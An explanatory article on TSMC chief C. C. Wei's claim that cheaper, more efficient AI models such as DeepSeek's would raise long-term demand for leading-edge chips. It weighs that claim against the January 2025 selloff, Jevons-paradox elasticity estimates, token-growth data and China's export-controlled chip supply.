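# C. C. Wei on DeepSeek, Cheaper AI Models and Demand for TSMC's Chips

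## What Wei said about DeepSeek, and when

C. C. Wei is chairman and chief executive of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. On TSMC's quarterly earnings call on 17 April 2025, Wei argued that more efficient AI models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, would increase long-term demand for the most advanced chips. In January, many investors had sold chip stocks for fear that cheaper AI would need fewer chips.

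TSMC matters to AI because most companies that design AI processors do not make them. In March 2025, when TSMC announced a larger investment in Arizona, it named Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Apple and Qualcomm among its customers. In its accounts, TSMC counts graphics processors (GPUs), custom AI chips and memory controllers for data centres as AI accelerators. Data centres use them to build models (training) and to run the finished models to answer requests (inference). According to *Q4 FY2024 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), AI accelerators brought in close to a mid-teens percentage of TSMC's $90 billion revenue in 2024.

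Wei's argument depends on "leading-edge silicon", meaning chips made with the newest and densest manufacturing processes. At TSMC in 2025 and 2026, these processes were mainly the 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre generations. The 5- and 3-nanometre processes supplied 52% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2024. Accelerators also need CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method for joining processors and memory, and TSMC could not build CoWoS capacity fast enough to meet orders in 2024.

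| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes its V3 model and the cost of training it |
| 16 January 2025 | TSMC holds its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| 27 January | Investors sell AI-linked shares in the United States |
| 3 February | The Taipei market reopens after the New Year holiday and TSMC falls there |
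| 17 April | Wei comments on DeepSeek during TSMC's next earnings call |

### The January call

TSMC (2025) reported fourth-quarter revenue of $26.88 billion on 16 January, 37% more than a year earlier. On the call that followed, neither Wei, nor the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, nor any of the analysts mentioned DeepSeek. DeepSeek had not yet released R1, but V3 was public, and DeepSeek had published its training cost about three weeks before. No one asked whether more efficient models might reduce the need for chips.

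The analysts did have more familiar doubts about AI demand. Sunny Lin of UBS asked whether cloud companies would keep up their spending, and Rick Hsu of Daiwa Securities asked about rumours that customers had cut CoWoS orders, which Wei denied. Brett Simpson of Arete Research asked about the large clusters of custom AI chips that Broadcom was forecasting. Wei replied that custom chips and graphics processors "all need a very leading-edge technology" and that their designers were all working with TSMC. He used that claim again in April as part of his argument about DeepSeek, so he already held this part of the argument before the selloff. Investors liked what they heard in January. *TSMC shares jump 5% after Nvidia supplier posts record profits* (McKenna, 2025) described a company whose customers were still raising their spending on AI.

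### What DeepSeek reported

V3 is a general-purpose language model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In its "mixture-of-experts" design, a routing step picks which parameters to use for each token (a fragment of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes). The model uses only 37 billion parameters, about 5.5% of the total, for any one token, which reduces the arithmetic in both training and inference. DeepSeek further reduced the computing resources needed by doing much of the training in 8-bit numbers and by compressing the data that the model holds in memory while it writes.

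In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reported that the full training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The main run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million of those hours, which was less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek calculated the famous $5.576 million training cost by assuming a rent of $2 per GPU hour.

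The $5.6 million covers one successful training run, and DeepSeek spent more than that to develop V3. In the same passage, the company said the figure excludes its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, because it is based only on GPU hours.

The reported GPU hours look sound. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) later compared them with general formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the computation it needs. For a model of V3's design, the formulas predict about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The predicted cost is lower, at $2.9 million, which implies about $1.16 per GPU hour rather than DeepSeek's $2. The comparison tests only cost, since the formulas do not predict the model's quality, but it makes hidden computation in the reported run less likely.

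R1, the model that set off the selloff, is a reasoning model, which means it writes out long intermediate working before it answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) dates its release to 20 January and describes its performance as comparable to that of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. R1 is open-weight, so anyone may download its parameters and run them, and its licence also lets others build on it. DeepSeek did not release the training data.

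DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers to a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this method raised the accuracy of a preliminary version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and that the model's answers grew much longer during training. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, plus 5,000 GPU hours to prepare data. This totals roughly 147,000 GPU hours, or just under $300,000 at $2 an hour, on top of the cost of V3. DeepSeek also ran smaller pilot experiments on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

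Early commentary mostly repeated the V3 figure. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* cites an estimate that V3 cost one-fiftieth as much as comparable models. That ratio holds only if the other models' costs also exclude research.

### The selloff

In the week after R1's release, DeepSeek's free chat assistant overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, according to a Reuters report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. At the end of that week, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost close to $600 billion in market value, which NBC DFW called the biggest one-day drop ever for a US company. TSMC's US-listed shares were down more than 15% at one point, Fortune (2025) reported, and the chip designer Broadcom, the equipment maker ASML and the software and cloud company Oracle also fell steeply.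 TSMC's shares ended the day 13% lower, according to Bloomberg's *TSMC shares in focus on return from holiday after DeepSeek jolt*.

The sellers had a reasonable case. AI-linked shares had soared because investors expected better models to need ever more computing, but DeepSeek had come close to the best American models with about two thousand export-grade chips. It had also published much of its method, and if others could copy it, AI companies might reach their goals with far smaller chip orders. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, stressed a different worry, that R1 could do advanced work without the most advanced semiconductors. That worry bears directly on TSMC, which earns most of its wafer revenue from its newest processes.

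A foundry would also struggle to adjust to lower demand, because it commits its capital expenditure, the money it spends on factories and equipment, years before it sells the resulting chips. TSMC had just announced a capital expenditure budget of $38 billion to $42 billion for 2025. A strategist at the investment bank Jefferies told clients he would cut his fund's holdings in both Nvidia and TSMC, citing "potentially dramatic implications". Investors could share these concerns without believing that AI would fail, if they thought that the same amount of AI would take less hardware and that demand for AI would not grow fast enough to make up the difference.

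TSMC's Taipei shares reacted late because the market was closed for the Lunar New Year. The last session before the holiday was on 22 January, and trading resumed on 3 February (Taipei Times, 2025). TSMC then fell 5.73% to NT$1,070, after losing as much as 6.6% during the day, according to The Edge Malaysia. DeepSeek was only part of the reason. Dealers quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares take a dive in 1st session* (2025) also blamed President Trump's new tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, and Trump had said on 27 January that he planned tariffs on semiconductors too. The 13% fall in New York is therefore the better measure of DeepSeek's effect on TSMC's valuation, although it covers only one day's trading.

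Liu and Li reported in *DeepSeek leaves ASIC prospects unscathed* that opinion in Taiwan's chip industry was also divided on whether more efficient models would raise or reduce demand for hardware.

Wei appears to have made no public comment on DeepSeek between the two earnings calls. On 10 February TSMC (2025) left its full-year outlook unchanged, but in a statement about earthquake losses. In the Arizona announcement in March, Wei spoke of AI "reshaping our daily lives" and of semiconductors as its foundation, again without mentioning the Chinese models.

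### The statement of 17 April

By April, tariffs had become the more urgent concern. Trump announced tariffs on Taiwan and many other countries on 2 April, and when the Taipei market next opened, on 7 April, it fell almost 10%, its largest one-day percentage loss on record. Tung and Hung reported in *Taiwan stocks plummet in biggest one-day drop on record after US tariffs* that TSMC's shares fell far enough to trigger the exchange's circuit breaker. In the days just before the call, the US government barred sales to China of the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.

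Wei brought up DeepSeek himself, in the scripted part of the call. The best transcript is Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2025), which incorporates corrections TSMC made afterwards. After repeating TSMC's January forecast for AI accelerators in 2025, Wei called recent developments "positive to AI's long-term demand outlook". He said that, in TSMC's assessment, reasoning models, "including DeepSeek", would "drive greater efficiency and help lower the barriers to future AI development". He expected people to use AI more widely as a result, and said that the models "all require use of leading-edge silicon". He concluded that the developments strengthened TSMC's conviction about long-term growth in 5G, AI and high-performance computing, then turned to the company's capacity planning.

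The argument has four steps:

1. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's make AI more efficient and make it easier to develop.
2. People and companies therefore use AI models more widely.
3. All of this use requires leading-edge silicon.
4. Long-term demand for TSMC's chips therefore grows.

The opening step combines two effects that can occur separately. Efficiency lowers the computing cost of a given task, while a lower barrier lets more developers take part. R1's open weights helped lower that barrier regardless of what the model cost to run. Wei's wording is also a little loose, because reasoning itself is computationally intensive. R1-Zero improved while writing longer answers, which require more computation. Much of the efficiency that alarmed investors came from the design of V3, which is not primarily a reasoning model.

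Cheaper models could plausibly lead to wider use, and few of the sellers would have denied it. But chip demand will rise only if the growth in use more than offsets the computing saved on each task, and Wei did not explicitly say that it would. Economists call this outcome the Jevons paradox. Other executives had used the term about DeepSeek, but Wei did not.

Wei's argument depends heavily on the word "all" in his claim about leading-edge silicon. He gave no reason for it on the call, although it matches what he had told Simpson in January about custom chips and graphics processors. It is also his answer to the worry about less advanced chips. If a good share of the new use ran on older hardware, AI could spread widely without doing much for TSMC's newest factories.

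That conclusion extends to TSMC's own sales only if TSMC, and not a rival, makes the leading-edge chips. Wei didn't state this premise, perhaps because his audience took it for granted.

Wei's remark is four sentences long. It gives no figures for how far costs would fall or use would rise, and no date by which the effect should appear. Wei said "in our assessment" and was reading from a script, so the remark was a prepared company position. That gives it more weight than an improvised answer, but it is still a seller's view of demand for its own product.

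### The response

In AllMind's *TSM Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), a transcript that includes the questions, DeepSeek's name appears only once, in Wei's prepared remarks. None of the eight analysts who spoke after him took up his argument about efficiency. They asked about tariffs, the H20 ban, the Arizona factories, profit margins and CoWoS. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan came closest when he raised "some concerns about AI demand" and talk of changes to CoWoS orders. Wei replied by describing supply. He said demand had been "almost insane" at the time of the January call, things were now "a little bit better", and TSMC still needed to double its capacity.

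Press coverage focused on the same topics as the analysts. Fortune (2025) led with Trump's trade policy and quoted Wei on the forecast for AI accelerators. Chen and Wu (2025), in *7 key things TSMC CEO CC Wei revealed about AI, US expansion*, singled out the second-quarter forecast as having impressed the market. TSMC (2025) warned in its own results release that it would watch the effect of tariffs on demand.

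The technology research firm Constellation Research was one of the few outlets to report the remark. Its summary, *TSMC's Q1* (2025), listed DeepSeek and other reasoning models as good news for long-term AI demand, but it quoted Wei as saying that AI models all require "the use of silicon". That quotation omits "leading-edge", which changes the claim a good deal, since almost any chipmaker could say that AI models require silicon. AllMind's version keeps "leading-edge" but prints "AI recent models" where Statementdog has "reasoning models", probably a mishearing.

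TSMC's US-listed shares rose about 3.5% in premarket trading on 17 April. GuruFocus' *Q1 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) gives the day's price as $151.74, a gain of 0.05%. Nobody could isolate the effect of Wei's four sentences about DeepSeek, because a strong quarterly forecast, the tariffs and the H20 ban were all moving the price at the same time.

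## Does cheaper AI raise total spending on computing?

Wei did not say whether wider use of AI would outweigh the computing saved on each task. Other technology executives had argued in January 2025 that it would, and they took the argument from a Victorian book about coal.

### Jevons and the elasticity of demand

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain would never run out of coal altogether but might some day "have to pay dear for fuel". He disagreed with contemporaries who expected better engines to solve the problem by getting more work out of less coal. "The very contrary is the truth," he wrote, as quoted in Monthly Review. Efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper, so people found more uses for it, the economy expanded, and Britain burned more coal than before.

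The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* explains that a gain in efficiency leads to this outcome, the Jevons paradox, only if demand responds strongly to price. The usual measure of that response is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. The paradox requires an elasticity above one.

Suppose a new AI model needs a tenth as much computing per token as the old one, and its seller cuts the price per token to a tenth as well. If the elasticity is a constant e, customers buy 10^e times as many tokens. Total computing therefore changes by a factor of 10^e ÷ 10, or 10^(e−1).

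| Elasticity (e) | Tokens used | Total computing | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | unchanged | 0.1 times | No rebound |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | Partial rebound |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | Growth in use cancels the saving |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | Jevons paradox |

At an elasticity of 0.5, AI use more than triples, but the need for computing falls by two thirds. Wider adoption alone therefore does not establish Wei's conclusion.

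In this example, spending on tokens changes by the same factor as the amount of computing used, because price and computing per token fall together. But if a company cuts its price tenfold by accepting a lower profit margin, each token still takes as much computing as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, its customers then spend about a third as much but use about three times as much computing. A price war could therefore hurt AI companies and still help chipmakers, at least until the AI companies can no longer afford the chips.

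The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, including what the models can do. That assumption fits AI badly.

### The argument in early 2025

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" on social media on 27 January, the day of the selloff. He predicted in the post, which Fortune reproduced, that as AI became more efficient and accessible, "we will see its use skyrocket". The next day, three Bank of America analysts told clients they expected companies to adopt AI faster as chatbots and agents became "simultaneously smarter and cheaper". Nvidia said in response to the selloff that inference needs large numbers of its processors. That week, Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of ASML, argued that cheaper AI would mean more applications and, in time, more chips.

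All of these companies had a financial interest in the answer. Nvidia sells the processors, ASML sells the machines that print them, and Microsoft rents out computing from data centres it was spending heavily to build. The Economist's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* called the logic "self-serving" but conceded that it had "a ring of truth". Microsoft's interest was less simple than Nvidia's, since it also buys chips and would have saved money if it needed fewer.

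The Economist illustrated the idea with lighting. According to the economist William Nordhaus, a Babylonian oil lamp gave about 0.06 lumens per watt, while a modern light-emitting diode can give 110, roughly 1,800 times as much. People used the gain to light far more of the world instead of paying less for the same light. But the example supports Nadella less than it appears to, because it covers thousands of years in which populations and incomes also grew, while a chip factory has to earn back its cost within a few years. It also measures light rather than the energy used to make it, so it shows wider use of light but not a rise in total energy consumption.

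The Kent Clark Center, at the University of Chicago's business school, was more doubtful. It argued that not every good resembles coal in the nineteenth century, and that the idea that demand for AI would soar enough to raise total spending was "at best, questionable". It also argued that DeepSeek had made the AI market look more competitive, so the large technology companies might not earn the profits implied by their share prices even if use did soar. That is a good reason to worry about Microsoft's valuation, but it matters less to TSMC, which makes chips for many of the competitors.

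### Attempts to measure the elasticity

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) produced the most careful estimates so far of how buyers respond to price. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy tokens from hundreds of models through one interface. Better models tend to cost more and also attract more users, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Several companies often host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter at different prices, and comparing them removes most of that distortion.

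The data contain 32,539 observations, each covering one host's sales of one model on one day. When Demirer and colleagues controlled only for the date and for features such as speed, they found an elasticity of 0.55. It rose to 1.08 when they also controlled for differences in quality between models. In their strictest test, they compared sales of the same model on the same day, controlled for lasting differences between hosts, and found an elasticity of 1.11.

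An elasticity of 1.11 barely meets Jevons's condition, and its standard error of 0.22 makes anything from about 0.7 to 1.5 plausible. A bigger problem with applying it to Wei's argument is that it measures the demand facing individual sellers. If one host cuts its price for a DeepSeek model and takes customers from another, its sales rise but total use of AI does not. The elasticity of the whole market must therefore be lower, which is why Demirer and colleagues interpreted their results as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. OpenRouter's software also chooses hosts for many customers, partly on price, so some of the measured response comes from an algorithm.

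They did not settle how AI use responds to lower prices in the long run. A company may need many months to decide where to use AI and to build the software, so this week's price will hardly affect how much AI it uses, even if a lasting fall in price changes its plans. TSMC plans its factories years ahead, so the long-run response is what matters to it, and nobody has measured that response well.

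Demirer and colleagues also examined how total use changed when new models came out. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, replaced use of its predecessor almost one for one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model that was not among the most capable, seemed to add to total use instead. This gives Wei some support, but the comparison covers only a few weeks around each launch, when other things could also have changed.

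*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, gives a much lower figure. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. If that held across the whole market, a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut computing by almost nine tenths. It almost certainly does not hold, because the comparison doesn't adjust for quality. Customers used Claude Sonnet 4, at $1.94 per million tokens, far more than a small Qwen model at five cents, presumably because Claude could do more for them.

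A discount on two OpenAI models came closer to an experiment. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenRouter offered Terra and Luna, the cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, at half price. OpenAI cut its own list prices three days into the offer, which brought the total reduction to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Use of Sol, the most capable version, which stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold. These figures imply elasticities of roughly 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

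Much of this was switching too. OpenRouter calculated that about three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. Market shares add up to 100% whether or not the market grows, but total use of most competitors' models also rose a little during the offer, although use of Anthropic's did not. At least some of the new tokens therefore probably did not replace use of other models. In the six days after the offer ended and both prices doubled, average daily use of Terra and Luna was 38% higher than during the discount. Something other than the current price evidently drove this increase, perhaps developers building the models into products after trying them.

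The episode also shows that a price can fall by more than efficiency improves. OpenAI credited one round of engineering work with cutting the cost of serving its model by 20%, but it cut Luna's list price by 80%. Unless other improvements made up the difference, OpenAI was accepting a lower margin, and each additional token needed nearly as much computing as before.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that it verified a Jevons effect for AI after a simulated 50% price cut. The buyers were also simulated, so the result depends on how the simulation represents demand and adds nothing to the market evidence.

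### Prices, volumes and spending up to late 2026

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the performance of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million tokens of input and between $2 and $4 per million tokens of output. Customers kept moving to better models, and the median score of the models they used, on an index of benchmark results, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year. The 2026 journal version of the study, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, describes firms as "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall".

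A customer who replaces an old model with a larger one at the same price per token may not use any less computing. The simple elasticity calculation misses this effect, which is good for chip demand.

Du (2026) found a similar split in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, and that of the middle class every 1.55 years. Flagship prices followed no clear trend, because reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much on average as other models. Some flagship models have become more expensive. Tunguz noted in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of its Opus 5.

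During 2026 the average price began to fall as well. Ramp makes software that US businesses use to manage their spending. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that those businesses paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens in September, down 41% from $1.15 in March. In Roytburg (2026), *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the fall to AI companies cutting prices and customers moving to cheaper models, often because employers had made a mid-priced model the default. The move to cheaper models reverses the upgrading of 2025 and probably reduces the computing used per token.

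Spending on AI has risen, though by much less than use. OpenRouter went from about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion, according to a16z's *The State of AI*, and Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, according to Dubach's *Jevons Paradox in AI* (2026). Among Ramp's customers, token use grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold while the price fell 43%, according to Tunguz's *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (2026). (Those three figures don't quite fit together, since 11.1 times the tokens at 57% of the price would mean 6.3 times the spending.) In a broader survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026), firms expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025.

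Total spending has gone up, but the price cut cannot be the main reason. For a 43% cut alone to produce 11 times the use, the elasticity would have to be about 4, or nearly 3 if the price is calculated from spending per token. Both numbers are far above any that researchers have measured for the whole market.

By the autumn there were also signs that spending had stopped growing. Median AI spending among the top 1% of Ramp's customers, who provide most of the AI companies' business revenue, fell 9.7% in August to $7,205 per employee a month. Ramp warned that the figure is volatile and that many engineers take August off. Dubach argued that volumes are now rising about as fast as prices are falling, which would mean that cheaper tokens add nothing to revenue.

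Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, went further. Citing new OpenRouter data, he wrote in late November that spending on tokens was flat and that the elasticity was approaching zero. These claims are hard to reconcile. Prices had fallen 13-fold in a year by his figure, and if spending stays level while prices fall, the elasticity is one. At zero, spending would fall as fast as prices. Both claims can be true if prices have recently stopped falling, or if use is growing for reasons unrelated to price. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers, as Kedrosky acknowledged, so they are a poor guide to the whole market. Even the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI and would like the answer to be yes, wrote in *Jevons or Bust* that it "seems like" lower prices cause the growth, "but it's a little hard to tell".

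### More tokens for each task

AI systems also now use more tokens per task, which accounts for much of the growth. Total computing is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens per task and the computing per token. DeepSeek's efficiency gains lowered the computing per token. Reasoning models raise the tokens per task because they produce long intermediate working. So do agents, programs in which a model does a job in many steps, such as writing, running and correcting code, and rereads much of its earlier work at each step.

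The change showed up quickly in OpenRouter's traffic. XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI* summarises the figures for 2025. The input to an average request quadrupled, the output tripled, and reasoning models' share of tokens rose from almost none to more than half. Programming accounted for most of the increase.

With longer answers, usage doesn't have to grow nearly as much for Wei's conclusion to hold. Suppose that computing per token falls tenfold while tokens per task rise fourfold. Each task then needs 40% of the old computing instead of 10%, so total computing rises if people run more than 2.5 times as many tasks. If answers stayed the same length, people would have to run more than ten times as many.

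Whether this counts as a Jevons effect depends on why the answers got longer. Cheap tokens make long reasoning affordable, and the growth that results is a response to price, as Wei's argument requires. But developers also train models to reason at length because the answers are better, and they would have done some of that at the old prices. Total token counts include growth from both causes, and no published study has separated them.

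Token counts also exaggerate the growth in computing, so Google's 330-fold growth in tokens does not mean that it needed 330 times the computing. Demirer and colleagues explain that a model can process its input in a single pass but has to produce its output step by step, which takes more work. When an agent sends the same text again, the host can often reuse stored results and skip most of the calculation. An agent that rereads a long file 50 times therefore adds many tokens but comparatively little computing.

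GPU rents offer a more direct check because they are the price of computing itself. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices tumbled in 2026, while *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose. If more efficient models had left the industry with spare computing, rents should have fallen too. Cloud companies described the same shortage. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in the second-quarter results that Amazon would not be able to meet all of its demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027. The higher rents make it hard to argue that efficiency had reduced the need for chips by late 2026, but they can't show that cheaper tokens caused the shortage, because rents also depend on how fast companies can build data centres and how much computing they use for training.

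## Does wider use of AI need TSMC's most advanced chips?

In his prepared remarks on the next earnings call, on 17 July 2025, Wei based the argument on tokens and did not mention DeepSeek. He said that "explosive growth in token volume" showed people were using AI models more, and that the extra computing this took would raise demand for leading-edge chips (*Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). He used almost the same words in October.

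In April, Wei predicted that AI use would widen, and by July he could cite growth that had already happened. But in July he inferred more computation directly from more tokens, although DeepSeek had just shown how much a developer could cut the computation needed for each token.

### From tokens to chips

Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs raised this problem on the October call. TSMC was forecasting that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-40s percentage each year until 2029. Lu said the number of tokens was growing much faster, so the gap would widen every year. "You are right," Wei replied, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). He explained that customers keep moving to newer manufacturing processes, and their chips then handle many more tokens. Wei answered "Exactly" when Lu asked whether better processes and chip designs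 could together keep up with exponential growth in tokens.

The relationship is simple:

Chips needed = tokens × computing per token ÷ computing per chip

Suppose that tokens rise tenfold, better models halve the computing per token, and a new chip does 2.5 times as much work as an old one. The number of chips needed then doubles (10 × 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 2). Tokens can therefore grow far faster than TSMC's sales without either figure being wrong. Wei's answer also means that TSMC's own progress, like DeepSeek's, reduces the number of chips needed for a given amount of AI.

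DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, show how much computing per token can be saved. When a model works on a long text, much of the computing goes into relating each new token to everything before it. V4 compresses its record of the earlier text and, in some of its layers, uses only the most relevant parts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on a text of a million tokens, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27% as much computing per token as the earlier V3.2, and the smaller V4-Flash needs 10%.

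If each token takes 27% as much computing as before, the number of tokens has to rise 3.7-fold to keep total computing level. If each chip also did 2.5 times as much work, tokens would have to rise more than ninefold before anyone needed more chips. This is close to a best case for efficiency. The reduction in computing is smaller on shorter texts, partly because V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, compared with 37 billion in V3.

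New manufacturing processes provide only part of the gain in computing per chip. Wei said in July that the 2-nanometre process would make chips 10% to 15% faster than an improved 3-nanometre process at the same power, and more than 15% denser. Together, those gains would multiply computing per chip by about 1.3, well short of the 2.5 in the example. The rest has to come from chip design and software. DeepSeek, for instance, sped up general inference work by 1.5 to 1.73 times on existing hardware by having the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time.

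Some design improvements help TSMC. If a customer makes an accelerator more powerful by adding silicon, TSMC sells more silicon per accelerator. Newer wafers also cost more. Wei reminded Lu in July that nobody should expect 2-nanometre wafers to sell at the 3-nanometre price. TSMC's revenue can therefore grow faster than the number of chips it makes.

The best reason to think AI use requires the most advanced chips is that they use less electricity. By Wei's figures, a 2-nanometre chip needs 25% to 30% less power than a 3-nanometre one at the same speed. A data centre with a fixed power supply could run at least a third more of them, which matters a great deal to a cloud company that cannot get more electricity. Newer chips are cheaper to run, but older chips can still do the work, and companies that already own them don't have to buy anything. AI companies also don't always use the newest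 process. Wei said in July that many AI products were still on 4-nanometre technology, a variant of the 5-nanometre generation, and would probably move to 3-nanometre over the next two years.

Wei's conclusion can hold even if some of the new AI use doesn't need leading-edge chips. If TSMC made every AI chip at the start of the example above and demand then doubled, its sales would grow as long as other manufacturers supplied less than half of the new total. TSMC is most likely to lose business to them in China.

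### Chips made in China

US export controls keep TSMC out of much of the Chinese AI market. The controls apply to the Taiwanese company because its factories use American technology. In January 2025, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked Wei about restrictions Washington had announced that week. Wei called the effect "manageable" and said TSMC was applying for special permits for the affected Chinese customers. According to *Q4 FY2024 · Earnings Call Transcript*, he was confident of getting some permits "so long as they are not in the AI area", and mentioned cars and cryptocurrency mining. Chinese designers of AI accelerators therefore have to look for another foundry. Fortune (2026) reported that Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, uses the Chinese foundry SMIC.

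The controls also reduce TSMC's orders from American customers, since Nvidia cannot sell its best chips in China. In July 2025, when sales of the H20 looked likely to resume, Wei called the prospect "very positive news" but did not raise his forecast. In October, Chan also asked about the Chinese government's efforts to discourage purchases of American chips. Wei said he expected dramatic growth in AI even if the Chinese market was "not available", and agreed that annual growth of 40% or more was achievable with limited opportunity there.

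DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips, but accounts differ on which chips it used to train V4. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported on the day of V4's release that DeepSeek had adapted the model to Huawei's chips, and that Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training. DeepSeek did not tell Reuters whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Fortune reported that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, which goes further than Huawei's claim.

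In November 2026, Unemployment Labs reported in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that four Chinese companies had moved from Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H800, to the newer Blackwell, which needs a US licence for export to China. Training begins with random numbers, and the way a chip generates them leaves a pattern that survives in the finished model. Unemployment Labs searched published models for these patterns and correctly identified the hardware behind all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

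| Company | Last model started on Hopper | First main model started on Blackwell | Estimated Blackwell GPUs for training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 1,100–1,650 |

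V4-Flash also started on Blackwell. The pattern shows which kind of chip generated the starting values. The same kind probably did most of the training, but other chips could have done part of it, so Huawei's claim about V4-Flash may also be true. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper. Meituan was the exception. It said it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on custom AI chips, and the model carried no Nvidia pattern. TSMC makes both Hopper and Blackwell chips, so most of the leading Chinese models probably started on chips it made.

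These training clusters are small, but Wei's argument was about wider use, which mostly means inference. Chinese chips are much more competitive at inference than at training. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in supporting inference but were struggling with training. According to the research firm TrendForce, V4 could run on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon from its release. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that by December 2026 DeepSeek was serving substantial traffic for a later model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's Ascend 950.

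DeepSeek's prices also depend on Huawei's supply. According to Baptista, DeepSeek blamed a shortage of high-end computing for charging up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash. It said the Pro price could fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems were available at scale. If a lower price leads more people to use V4-Pro, as Wei's argument predicts, much of the extra demand for chips will go to Huawei and SMIC.

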